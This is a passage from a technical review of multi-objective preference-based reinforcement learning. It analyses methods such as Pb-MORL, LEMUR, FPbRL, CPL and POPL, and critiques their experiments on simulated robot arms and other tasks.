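The last assumption can't hold at weights where the best policy changes. In the running example, policies A, B and C score (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10) for speed and safety, so the best policy switches between A and C at equal weights. A fine grid of weights would still find both A and C.

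For each weight vector on such a grid, the basic procedure compares every pair of policies and keeps those that no other policy beats. As the segments become infinitely long, every policy it keeps is Pareto-optimal, provided all the weights are positive. If all the weight were on speed, for example, a policy scoring (10, 0) would tie with A and be kept. If the front is convex, the procedure finds all of it.

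Weights of one and zero are enough for fronts of any shape, because answers about one objective at a time show directly whether one policy dominates another. A procedure that uses these answers discards D, at (3, 3), and keeps A, B and C. Mu and colleagues also prove that if a learned reward ranks all segments as the teacher does, a policy that maximises it is optimal for that teacher under the given weights.

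The segments must be long because a short clip may not reflect the rest of the run. A corollary gives a finite length when any two segments differ by at least a minimum amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, weighted rewards of at most 1 per step and a minimum difference of 1, the segments need 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps, although in one task six steps covered the whole episode.

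A robot arm has infinitely many possible policies, so comparing every pair is also impossible. The practical algorithm instead uses envelope Q-learning to train a weight-conditioned policy on the learned rewards. Envelope Q-learning maximises weighted sums, so it can't select B even if B is known from the answers to be Pareto-optimal.

### How Pb-MORL performed

In each round of training, the scripted teacher judges each of 300 pairs of segments under ten weight vectors, giving 3,000 answers. The algorithm fits the reward model to these answers, recalculates the reward of every stored step, and continues training the policy. A person working at the pace of the human teachers in LEMUR's small trial would need about seven hours to judge one round.

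Mu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, none of which involved a robot arm. The *oracle* in these tests, meaning a comparison run on the true rewards, was envelope Q-learning. Pb-MORL's results relative to it were:

| Task | Objectives | Expected utility | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine treasure hunt | 2 | Comparable | – |
| Choosing fruit from a tree | 6 | Equal | Higher |
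| Gathering gold and gems | 3 | Close to the best possible | Less favourable |
| Running an energy store | 2 | Higher | Equal |
| Driving on a three-lane highway | 3 | Higher | Higher |

Pb-MORL's wins over the oracle are odd because the scripted teacher's answers come from the same rewards that the oracle uses directly. Mu and colleagues suggest that comparisons emphasise the relative merits of behaviours, such as safe over aggressive overtaking, and so guide learning more steadily. On the highway, the oracle's performance rose, fell sharply and then slowly recovered, while Pb-MORL's stayed stable. A learned reward can be easier to optimise than the true one, but it can't contain information about the task that the true reward lacks. The wins therefore show mainly that envelope Q-learning struggled with the original rewards, and a better-tuned oracle might well have done better than Pb-MORL.

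### One reward model per teacher

LEMUR gets its separate rewards from separate teachers. Adikari and colleagues train the system as follows:

1. *Explore.* Before asking any questions, the robot looks for unfamiliar situations, for 100,000 steps in the drawer task. Its temporary reward is the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state it has visited, so it earns more in places it has rarely been.
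2. *Ask.* Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step segments, drawn at random from the exploration data.
3. *Fit.* The system trains one reward model per teacher, using only that teacher's answers.
4. *Relabel.* It recalculates the rewards of all stored steps with the new models, because the policies would otherwise learn from outdated rewards.
5. *Train.* Six policies learn from different weighted sums of the teachers' rewards, using the MORL/D framework. All six add their experience to one shared store and learn from it. The system then returns to step 2.

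Even in later rounds, the questions come only from the exploration data. The teachers never see what the trained policies do, so they can't correct a policy that scores well on a faulty reward. Christiano's method allows such corrections by showing teachers new clips from the policy as it improves.

The scripted teachers also answer under varying weights, as in Pb-MORL, but the weights stay close to each teacher's own. For the teacher who gives progress a weight of 0.6, that weight varies from question to question around a mean of 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Each reward model can then learn the separate components, but only well enough to be accurate for similar weights.

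A human teacher would again have trouble answering such questions, but LEMUR can work without them. Adikari and colleagues replaced these models with ordinary ones that predict a single number per teacher and need no stated weights. On the half-cheetah, the system still learned good compromises, though with somewhat lower returns and more variation between runs. This simpler version is more promising for human teachers.

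Other tests on the half-cheetah support the design. The policies were adequate with only 260 questions per teacher instead of the usual 3,900. Performance remained reasonable when the program flipped 15% of the answers, while Pb-MORL's performance got worse. With three or four teachers, the policies came close to those trained on the true rewards. Longer segments improved the final result, and choosing the questions cleverly helped only a little.

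Adikari and colleagues also tried to find compromises with less computation by training one policy per teacher and averaging the two networks' parameters. This failed. The halfway policy earned returns of 820 and 498 from the two teachers, while policies four-fifths of the way to either end earned at least 2,332 and 1,485.

### The drawer task

In the drawer task, one scripted teacher gives progress a weight of 0.6 and low effort a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses these weights. The six policies trade the teachers off against each other, so the combined weight on progress can only lie between 0.4 and 0.6. LEMUR therefore explores only the compromises between these two teachers rather than the full front between progress and effort.

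The teachers also disagree less than you would expect from their weights. Under the rewritten Meta-World reward, the teacher who supposedly favours low effort can gain up to 4 points per step from progress but lose at most 0.24 from effort. Both teachers' preferences therefore depend mainly on shutting the drawer and only slightly on effort.

The results for the drawer are mixed, as the averages and standard deviations over five runs show:

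| Measure | LEMUR | Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (millions, higher is better) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |
| Rank correlation of learned and true reward | 0.520 | 0.231 |

Pb-MORL has the higher average hypervolume, but the difference of 0.63 million is smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 million, so the test doesn't show which method is better on this measure. LEMUR's lower sparsity suggests more even coverage, but sparsity also varied widely. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR's success rate came closest to the oracle's, but they plot the rates over training without stating the final figures.

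LEMUR's reward models were much less accurate on the drawer task than on the hopping robot, with rank correlations of 0.520 and 0.945 respectively. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the models put about 68% of pairs of states in the right order on the drawer task and about 90% on the hopping robot, compared with 50% for guessing. They ranked whole runs on the drawer task about as poorly as they ranked states. One possible reason is that an arm exploring at random seldom closes a drawer properly, so the teachers had few good examples to compare.

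Outside the drawer task, LEMUR clearly beat Pb-MORL on hypervolume only with the hopping robot (3.67 million to 2.27 million). The two scored about the same on the half-cheetah and the lunar lander.

Adikari and colleagues attribute Pb-MORL's weaker results to its single reward model, which has to learn from the contradictory answers of both teachers. This explanation is doubtful if each answer comes with the weights used to produce it. Both scripted teachers apply their weights to the same hidden reward, so they would agree whenever the weights were the same, and pooling their answers should give the model twice as much data. On the half-cheetah, the two methods' learned rewards were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.710 and 0.701, but on the hopping robot Pb-MORL reached only 0.512. It is unclear whether both methods received the same information, because LEMUR's teachers answer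 under varying weights in one appendix, while both methods' teachers answer under fixed weights in another.

### Two authors as teachers

LEMUR's one test with people used the half-cheetah, not the robot arm. Two of the paper's authors acted as teachers, one with written instructions to prefer fast running and the other with written instructions to prefer calm, low-effort movement. They watched pairs of clips side by side and could choose one, call them equal or skip the pair. Each answered 200 questions, in eight sessions of 25, and the robot trained for 60,000 steps after each session.

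For comparison, Adikari and colleagues trained one ordinary policy on each teacher's answers alone. The first teacher's robot bounded with long strides, and the second teacher's robot crouched and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues describe the policy from LEMUR as a balance between the two, but give no scores. The trial shows that a few hundred human answers can produce visibly different gaits. It gives little evidence of how well the system would work for ordinary users, who have no instructions about what to want and don't know how the method works.

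### Why did the single-reward baselines fail?

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with two simple alternatives. The "utilitarian" baseline learns a reward from each teacher, averages the rewards, and trains one policy on the average. The "naive" baseline pools all the answers, fits one reward model, and trains one policy on it. In all four environments, both baselines' returns stayed poor and flat throughout training. Adikari and colleagues conclude that merging conflicting rewards into a single number harms performance.

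The utilitarian baseline's result is suspicious, because the average of two sound rewards is a legitimate goal. On the drawer task, that average gives progress and effort weights of 0.5 each. LEMUR starts its six policies with evenly spaced weights over the teachers, so one policy begins at 0.52 and 0.48 and another at the reverse. Those two policies have almost the same goal as the utilitarian baseline, yet only LEMUR learns.

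The teachers on the half-cheetah also conflict too little to explain the failure. The returns of 2,332 and 1,485 in the parameter-averaging test imply a total reward of about 4,000 for forward movement and a control penalty of only about 200. Both teachers therefore mostly reward speed, and a policy trained on their average should score well with both. In the same test, single policies trained on either teacher's learned reward had evidently learned to run, since blends close to them earned these returns. An agent that can learn from weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and from 0.4 and 0.6, should also be able to learn from 0.5 and 0.5.

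Two further experiments on the half-cheetah support the same conclusion. In one, all six policies trained with random weights that changed at every update, so over time each policy in effect optimised the equal average of the objectives. In the other, all six optimised the same fairness formula. Both versions did about as well as standard LEMUR, so giving the policies the same compromise goal did not hurt performance.

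The baselines lacked the rest of LEMUR's training system. Removing the shared store of experience hurt LEMUR's performance more than removing either relabelling or the initial exploration. All methods had the same number of simulation steps, but a baseline's single policy learned only from its own behaviour and the exploration data, while each of LEMUR's six policies also learned from the other five. If one of the six discovered how to run, the rest could copy it, but a baseline policy that got stuck had no other policy to learn from.

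Best-in-set scoring also favours LEMUR, so it can widen the gap between LEMUR and the baseline. But it can't hide a policy's improvement, because the baseline's own best recent result would have risen if the baseline had improved.

The single agents therefore most likely explored poorly or had unsuitable settings. They used settings chosen for the population, with the number of policies reduced to one. A fair test would train six policies with a shared store, all on the plain average of the learned rewards, and compare them with LEMUR. Training one agent on the average of the true rewards would show whether the learned rewards caused the flat curves. Without these controls, the curves are weak evidence against single rewards.

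LEMUR's results against its own oracle are more informative, because the oracle is the same six-policy system trained on the true rewards. On the half-cheetah, Adikari and colleagues widened the disagreement between the two teachers until their weights were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). LEMUR still achieved more than 90% of the oracle's return for both teachers, with a random policy's return counted as zero. On the hopping robot, it reached 81–87% with the usual teachers and 86–97% with more strongly opposed ones. Separate reward models can therefore replace hand-written rewards with a modest loss in performance, at least for scripted teachers that use weighted sums.

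### A vector reward inside one fairness formula

FPbRL, short for fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning, learns a vector reward but trains a single policy. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat each objective as a user who deserves fair treatment. They combine the scores with the *generalised Gini welfare function*, which sorts the scores from worst to best and gives the worst one the largest weight:

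welfare = w₁ × (worst score) + w₂ × (next worst) + …, with w₁ > w₂ > …

In the experiments, each weight is half the one before. With two objectives and weights of 1 and 0.5, policy A scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Policy B also scores 6 (4 + 2), as does policy C. With weights of 1 and 0.25, B scores highest, with 5, while A and C each score 3.5. The designer's choice of weights therefore determines how much balance the robot aims for, and the user can't change it after training.

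The reward model assumes that the teacher judges segments by the same formula. It predicts a vector of rewards for each step, adds these vectors up over each segment, applies the formula to the totals, and puts the results into the Bradley-Terry model. The teacher gives only an overall preference, without stating weights or naming an objective.

Such verdicts give little information about the components. The formula sorts the scores, so swapping speed and safety does not change the result, and no verdict can show which component is which. For segments one step long, a model with identical components could fit the verdicts as well as the true vector. Longer segments give some information, because a segment that is fast at first and safe later has totals that are better balanced than the scores at any single step. FPbRL may still learn a useful measure of fairness, but its components need not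 match objectives that a user would recognise.

The teacher applies the formula to individual segments, but policy training applies it to average returns. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the coin toss between A and C would therefore score 8.25 in training, although no single run of it scores more than 6.

Siddique and colleagues tested FPbRL with scripted teachers in three simulated environments, none with a robot arm. In one, the system had to protect both sea otters and the abalone they eat. FPbRL kept the two populations more even than standard preference learning did, and had the highest welfare score. Since the teacher's answers came from the welfare formula, these results mostly confirm that the method can optimise the formula it assumes. A journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds short-sighted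 and error-prone scripted teachers, and reports that the policies remain both efficient and fair.

On the drawer task, FPbRL was the baseline that reached a large hypervolume without ever succeeding. This is weak evidence against the fairness formula. Adikari and colleagues trained FPbRL with PPO, an algorithm that discards old experience, to stay faithful to the original method. When they trained LEMUR and its oracle with PPO on the half-cheetah, both learned far more slowly. The version of LEMUR that optimised the fairness formula with the faster algorithm did about as well as the standard one. The reported results for FPbRL also contain an error. Its hypervolume on the hopping robot has a mean of 72,000 and a standard deviation of 4.57 million, which is impossible for five numbers that can't be negative.

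One fair policy doesn't suit every user, so Siddique and colleagues learned a set of fair policies in later work where the rewards were known.

### Language models as labellers

Language models could answer the thousands of questions that these methods need answered, and they can easily judge one objective at a time. For chatbots, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label answers separately for principles such as factuality and toxicity, then trained one preference model per principle. These labels play the same role as answers to "which clip is faster?" and "which clip is safer?"

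Most work on controlling machines has not learned a separate reward for each objective. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used a small language model to train a simulated traffic light to let many cars through with low carbon emissions. The program turned each segment into a text description that included the number of cars and the grams of carbon. The model assessed two segments on every objective, compared them using the user's stated priorities, and returned one overall label, or none if it was unsure. The system then trained a single reward on these labels. It did better than single-objective baselines but worse than a baseline that combined the objectives in a linear reward.

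Zhao and colleagues' system produces a judgement on each objective and then discards it. With a small change to the prompt, the system could also output one label per objective, which would provide the data for a vector reward. Their prompts also state priorities in words, such as reducing emissions with at most a slight loss of traffic flow. A person could follow this much more easily than a weight of 0.7.

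Work on robot arms has so far used language models for other parts of the process. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang have a language model write the separate rewards as code and use preferences only to fit the weights between them. This leaves very few numbers to learn, and people can read the rewards. But if the language model omits an objective, changing the weights can't add it. The method nearly matched the success rate of expert-written rewards on two Meta-World tasks and exceeded it on a cabinet-opening task from another suite. The experiments mainly measured success, so they don't show whether the fitted weights gave users the trade-off they wanted.

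People's explanations can also help. In the method of Leite and colleagues (2024), people can add a written comment to their choice, and a language model uses it to pick out the moments in a clip that mattered most. A comment such as "it swung too close to the glass" would show both which objective the person had in mind and when it mattered. The same approach could turn one explained choice into several labels, one per objective.

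The labeller still has to perceive the difference between two clips. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare images of robot-arm behaviour, and reports that such models often give no answer when the difference is hard to see. Its system picks pairs that are easier to tell apart, and reached an average success rate of 88.9%, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines. Its comparisons cover the task as a whole, and separate questions about grip force or motor strain would be harder because these barely show in an image. The traffic model could judge emissions only because the program gave it the figure, and a labeller would need to be given an arm's force readings in the same way.

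## Can the trade-offs be recovered when nobody says which objective a preference reflects?

A search over policies can find behaviours that suit different groups of people even if nobody records who gave which answer. But unlabelled comparisons often fit several sets of groups equally well, so the search may also return behaviours that suit nobody.

Pb-MORL stores weights with every answer, and LEMUR stores which teacher gave it. A company that collects ratings of its robot's behaviour from thousands of customers may have neither. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) for this situation. It treats each answer as an objective and looks for policies that agree with as many compatible answers as possible.

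### Scoring clips with a policy

In its robot experiments, POPL uses no reward model. It checks whether a policy makes the actions in the preferred clip more probable than those in the other clip. This idea comes from contrastive preference learning (CPL), which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) developed to train a policy directly on comparisons.

CPL models people's choices differently from Christiano's method, which assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. Suppose the only reward is for a closed drawer, and the drawer stays open in two clips. The gripper moves towards the handle in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so Christiano's method predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would choose the first.

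The alternative is to assume people judge by *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's actions are than the best ones available. Moving towards the handle has little regret, and moving away has more. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that regret predicts real people's choices better than total reward does.

To measure regret, let A\*(s, a) be the *optimal advantage* of action a in state s. It is the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally, minus the return from behaving optimally throughout. A clip's regret is minus the discounted sum of its advantages. Calculating advantages normally requires a reward and a lot of trial and error, but Hejna and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy a bonus for randomness, with strength α. A known result then links the optimal policy π\* to the advantages:

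A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

The log-probability that the policy gives to an action can therefore stand in for the advantage. Let L₁ and L₂ be the discounted sums of log π(a | s) over clips 1 and 2. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(L₁ − L₂))).

For example, suppose two clips have two actions each, with α = 1 and no discounting. If the policy gives each action in clip 1 a probability of 0.5 and each action in clip 2 a probability of 0.3, the clips' probabilities are 0.25 and 0.09. The model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.74. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the recorded answers, so it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

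Many policies fit a limited number of answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Making all the recorded actions more probable then reduces the loss, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. A variant in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy instead.

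CPL works well on robot arms. Hejna and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. Their main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward from the comparisons and then trains a policy on it. With state numbers as input and one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods were about level on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had about a fifth as many parameters. A scripted teacher labelled the comparisons by regret, which suits CPL.

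With 100 real human answers about a hopping robot, CPL scored higher than P-IQL (109 to 89), but with 500 answers about a walking robot, it scored lower (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that regret was a poor model of the walking answers because one person had given them all by following rules planned in advance.

Like Christiano's method, CPL fits one policy to all the answers. A fast clip may have almost no regret for someone who wants speed and a lot for someone who wants safety, and CPL cannot represent both views.

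### Every answer as an objective

POPL keeps a population of policies and tests each one on the recorded preferences. A policy *passes* a preference if it gives the preferred clip a higher probability than the other. Unlike CPL, POPL ignores the size of the difference, so each preference is a pass-or-fail objective.

The table shows four candidate policies for the drawer task, using the names from the running example. A is fast, C is safe, B is a compromise and D is poor. Speed raters gave preferences 1 and 2, and safety raters gave preferences 3 and 4, but the algorithm's input doesn't include which group gave each preference.

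| Policy | Preference 1 | Preference 2 | Preference 3 | Preference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| B | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| C | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| D | pass | fail | fail | fail |

POPL chooses a policy for the next round by *lexicase selection*, a technique from evolutionary computing. Moore and Stanton (2021), for instance, apply it to simulated movement on a wall-crossing task. The algorithm shuffles the preferences and goes through them in order. At each one, it discards the candidates that fail, or skips the preference if all the remaining candidates fail. It stops when one candidate is left, and picks at random if several are left at the end.

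Two shuffles of the same table can select different policies:

| Step | Shuffle 1, 4, 2, 3 | Shuffle 3, 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| First preference | 1: keep A, B, D | 3: keep B, C |
| Next preference | 4: all fail, so skip it | 1: keep B |
| Next preference | 2: keep A | – |
| Selected | A | B |

Over all 24 orders, the algorithm selects A nine times, C nine times, B six times and D never. Each shuffle in effect sets at random whose answers matter most. When a speed rater's answer contradicts a safety rater's, the one that comes first in the shuffle prevails, and the other can prevail in the next selection.

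Shuffling the preferences gives raters in the minority a better chance than a pooled reward does. If safety raters supply only 10% of the preferences, one of their answers still comes first in about one shuffle in ten, so policies that suit them can stay in the population.

### Selection and random noise

Selection alone can't create better policies, so POPL also changes them at random. On Meta-World, the procedure is as follows:

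1. Train a network to imitate the recorded demonstrations, which is known as *behaviour cloning*. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units.
2. Create a population of policies that share this network but differ in its last layer.
3. Draw 512 preferences from the data, and replace them with a new draw every 25 rounds.
4. In each round, take 256 of these preferences and run lexicase selection repeatedly until the new population is full. The same policy can win more than once.
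5. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the last layer of every policy.
6. Return to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when average performance levels off.

For the button-pressing task, the last layer has about 4,100 parameters, a tenth of the network's total. Each round takes little computation because only this layer changes, so the program can calculate the output of the earlier layers once and reuse it. But the search records only which policies passed, not which way to change a parameter. CPL gets that direction from gradients, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues name the search's lack of gradients as a limitation.

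### Does the theorem justify the search?

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a group as people who rank all the clips identically. They justify looking for Pareto-optimal policies by proving that, without noise, the optimal policy for any group is Pareto-optimal with respect to all the groups' preferences.

The paper defines "Pareto-optimal" in an unusual way. A policy qualifies if it passes at least one preference that no other policy in the set passes. In the table, only A passes preference 2 and only C passes preference 4, so both qualify. B doesn't qualify, even though no other policy dominates it.

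The theorem applies this definition to the set of all possible policies, where no policy can meet it, because a tiny change to a policy's probabilities produces a different policy that satisfies the same preferences. The proof uses something close to the ordinary definition, based on dominance. The theorem makes more sense under that definition, but it still needs two further assumptions.

The proof assumes that a group's optimal policy passes all of that group's preferences. This assumption holds if the group judges by undiscounted regret and "optimal" includes CPL's bonus for randomness, because the policy's log-probabilities then rank the clips as the group does. It can be false if the group judges by total reward. Suppose one clip shows the arm fumbling with an almost shut drawer and finally closing it, and another shows the arm starting far away and reaching smoothly for the handle.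 A rater who counts only results prefers the fumbling clip, but the optimal policy is more likely to produce the smooth reach.

The next step in the proof is that if another policy did at least as well on every recorded preference, that policy would be the group's optimal one. This doesn't follow, because a policy can agree with all of a group's recorded answers without being optimal for the group. Suppose the data contain only preference 1, from a speed rater, and preference 3, from a safety rater. Policy A passes only preference 1, C passes only preference 3, and B passes both. B then dominates A and C, the best policies for the two groups, and lexicase selection picks B every time.

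The theorem does hold if every group has ranked every pair of clips. To match A, another policy would have to pass all the speed raters' preferences. It would then fail all the safety raters' preferences that contradict those, just as A does, so it couldn't dominate A. But in the robot experiment, the preferences came from the two groups at random. With few preferences about each kind of clip, the search may favour compromises over the policies that each group would like best.

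### When almost everything is Pareto-optimal

Dominance also becomes rare as the number of objectives grows. If two policies each pass a random half of the preferences, the chance that the first dominates the second is 25% with four preferences, 0.3% with 20, and about 1 in 10³² with 256. Real candidates share most of their network, so they are more alike and one dominates another more often. Even so, with hundreds of preferences, Pareto-optimality is only weak evidence that a policy is good.

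Lexicase selection is more demanding than dominance. A policy that passes only one of 256 preferences is Pareto-optimal if every other policy fails that preference. If each of the other 255 preferences is passed by at least one other policy, lexicase selects this policy only when its one preference comes first, which happens in one shuffle in 256. Policies that pass many compatible preferences are selected far more often.

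Wrong answers are more harmful, because POPL treats each one as if it reflected a real objective. If each preference eliminates half of the remaining candidates, a population of 500 shrinks to one after about nine preferences. If 10% of answers are wrong, the chance that all nine are right is 39%. Repeated rounds with different shuffles may average out some errors. The summary of POPL in the Reinforcement Learning Journal's *Cover Pages* (2025) says that the theorem applies only in noiseless conditions, and that practical uses will have to deal with noise and the choice of regularisation.

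Regularisation determines which answers count as contradictory. A large enough network could memorise almost any set of answers, as long as no two people gave opposite answers about the same pair of clips. One policy could then satisfy both groups' preferences without behaving sensibly for either. POPL can separate the groups only if its policies are too simple to memorise the answers this way, and adjusting just the last layer helps keep them simple.

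### Fast and safe robot arms

For the Meta-World experiment, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues invented a group that wants speed and a group that wants safe, slow joint movements. They added these penalties to the task's reward:

- *Speed group*: 10/T for every step until the robot reaches the goal, where T is the maximum number of steps, plus 0.1 times the joints' combined angular velocity.
- *Safety group*: 10 times the joints' combined angular velocity, plus 0.1/T for every step until the robot reaches the goal.

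They then trained one policy on each reward for a million steps and saved a copy every 100,000 steps. The copies produced 600 demonstrations of varying quality, which they cut into clips of 150 steps. To simulate a speed rater, they marked as preferred whichever clip the fully trained speed policy was more likely to produce. They simulated safety raters in the same way. The learning algorithms received these preferences without labels showing which group of raters each came from.

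The two baselines for POPL were plain behaviour cloning and MultiCPL. MultiCPL starts from the same cloned network and uses CPL to train many copies of the last layer, each with 50 updates on batches of 16 preferences.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds and present the results as box plots, without numerical values. For both groups, the best policy in POPL's population tended to score higher than the best from MultiCPL or behaviour cloning. POPL's best compromise, meaning the single policy that did best across both groups, was also better than theirs. In one button-pressing run shown in detail, POPL found policies that scored well under both rewards.

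POPL found good policies for both groups without being told that there were two, which supports the basic idea. The result is weaker evidence that lexicase selection is a good way to find such policies. MultiCPL has no mechanism for separating groups. Its copies all learn from the same pooled answers and differ mainly in the batches they are trained on. POPL's random noise makes its population more varied, and a more varied population has an advantage under best-in-set scoring even if the selection step contributes nothing. A useful control would add the same noise to the cloned policy, skip the selection, and score the best policies in the same way.

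The results also lack an upper bound for each group. The team had already used policies trained on each group's true reward to label the clips. Plotting those policies' scores would have shown how close POPL came to the best achievable behaviour. Training one CPL policy on each group's answers, with the labels restored, would have shown how much performance was lost without the labels. It would also have shown whether gradient training finds better policies than random noise when both have the same information.

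All the raters were scripted, and they suit the method unusually well. They never make mistakes, and they judge each clip by its probability under a policy, which is also how POPL and CPL score clips. A person watching a video might judge by the outcome or miss a brief jerk of the elbow.

The two groups may also disagree less than their names suggest. An arm that follows the same path twice as fast has twice the angular velocity for half as many steps, so without discounting its total safety penalty is unchanged. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary movement more than fast movement. The speed penalty is also small, adding up to at most 10 over a whole run, which is the most that Meta-World's rewritten reward can give in one step. If T is 500, each step of delay lowers the reward of someone in the speed group by 0.02, and movement lowers it by more than that whenever the combined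 angular velocity is above 0.2. Both groups should therefore like an arm that goes straight to the button and then stops.

The conflict is clearer in a simpler gridworld experiment, where an agent had to reach a goal through a top or bottom door and each of two groups preferred a different door. POPL produced policies for both doors, while MultiCPL's policies all suited the same group. In a test on chatbot answers judged by real raters, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 17.6% of trick prompts with POPL, down from 25.1%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%.

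### Keeping one person's views together

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning can't replace POPL for robots because it doesn't track which values belong to the same person. For example, suppose a run passes through two of three situations, X, Y and Z. Half of the raters value X and Y at 1 and Z at 0, and the other half value them the reverse way.

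| Run | Value to the first half | Value to the second half |
|---|---|---|
| X then Y | 2 | 0 |
| Y then Z | 1 | 1 |

The run through X and Y gives all its value to the first half of the raters, while the run through Y and Z treats both halves equally. A distributional model learns only that each situation is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it rates the two runs the same. POPL can distinguish them because each candidate is a complete policy or reward function that represents one consistent point of view.

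The difference matters less for a chatbot's single answer, which the model can score as a whole. A robot makes many decisions in a run, and a cautious rule applied to each step separately can fail to detect that the same people lose out every time.

### Why pairwise comparisons can't identify the groups

The usual statistical approach to hidden groups is a *mixture model*. It assumes that there are K groups, that a share q₁, q₂ and so on of the answers comes from each, and that every group has its own reward. If Rₖ is the total reward of a clip according to group k, the chance that a random rater prefers clip 1 is

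P(1 ≻ 2) = Σₖ qₖ σ(Rₖ(clip 1) − Rₖ(clip 2)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Training would estimate the shares and the rewards together.

Unlabelled comparisons don't contain enough information for this. Each row of the following table describes a different population of raters, half of whom hold each ranking:

| Population | Ranking held by one half | Ranking held by the other half |
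|---|---|---|
| Speed against safety | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Balanced against safe | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Fast against balanced | A, C, B | B, C, A |

In all three populations, A, B and C each beat each of the others half the time. The populations want different things from the robot, but no number of unlabelled comparisons among these policies can show which population gave the answers. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites a more general theoretical result that rules out extending learning from pairwise comparisons to mixtures of rewards.

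POPL faces the same limit. If it were given these answers and a candidate for each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, it would classify all six as Pareto-optimal and select them equally often. In each population, only two of the six rankings would belong to real groups. Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the Pareto-optimal policies include those of the real groups.

In practice, the clips share features such as speed and force, so a simple policy can't rank them in every possible way. This rules out many rankings that nobody holds. Some unwanted policies are harmless if users can try several policies and choose one, but they make the set of policies a poor guide to which groups exist or how large they are.

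### Rankings, and knowing who answered

Asking each person to rank more than two clips solves the problem in the example, because the first population always puts B in the middle, the second A, and the third C. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use rankings to learn a mixture of rewards. Their system chooses which trajectories to ask about next, because trials with robots are expensive. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander with several tasks and on a real Fetch robot, with users who had different preferences, and report that it learned the separate rewards and needed less data than the methods they adapted for comparison.

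A ranking gives more information about a rater's objective than a single comparison does, because all of its parts come from one person. Suppose 60% of raters favour speed and give clips A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while the rest favour safety and give them 0, 1 and 2. If a rater prefers A to B, the probability that they favour speed rises from 60% to 80% under the Bradley-Terry model. If they rank A first, B second and C last, it rises to 97% under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each place as a choice among the remaining clips.

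Rankings can also distinguish two groups from one person with unusual tastes. Bıyık describes a driver who likes both aggressive and timid driving but dislikes anything in between, because it could cause an accident. One non-linear reward can describe this driver, so separate aggressive and timid groups are unnecessary. If the fast policy A represents aggressive driving and C represents timid driving, the driver ranks the intermediate policy B last.

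Recording an anonymous number for each rater would provide much of the same information as a ranking. If the same person prefers A to B and B to C, those two comparisons rank all three, and the rater doesn't have to say which objective they had in mind. POPL does not use such numbers even when they are available.

Latent-variable methods depend on this link between a rater's answers. They describe each rater by a short list of numbers, which the system infers from several of the rater's answers. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input. Raters can then differ by degrees, for example in how much speed they would give up for safety, instead of having to belong to one of a few groups. The inferred numbers may not correspond to objectives anyone could name.

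Mixture models usually require the researcher to choose the number of groups in advance. *Mixture-Model Preference Learning for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) avoids this with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which the number of groups can grow with the data. The method is meant to identify a small set of typical value systems among people choosing between many objectives. Some of its questions test which value system applies, and others test how that system trades the objectives off. It is intended for optimisation problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money, and it has a theoretical guarantee under mild assumptions. A robot company could likewise first ask questions to find out which group a customer resembles, then ask about finer differences.

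## What can be learned when a person says that neither behaviour is better?

When a person declines to rank two clips because one robot was faster and the other safer, the refusal is evidence that the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues use such refusals to learn a vector reward without asking which objective the person had in mind. In theory, their method, *comparison-based reinforcement learning*, works well for two objectives, but for three or more the answers no longer determine what the objectives are.

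### Four possible answers

For each pair of clips, the person gives one of four answers:

- *First better*: the first clip is clearly preferable.
- *Second better*: the second clip is clearly preferable.
- *Equal*: the clips are equally good.
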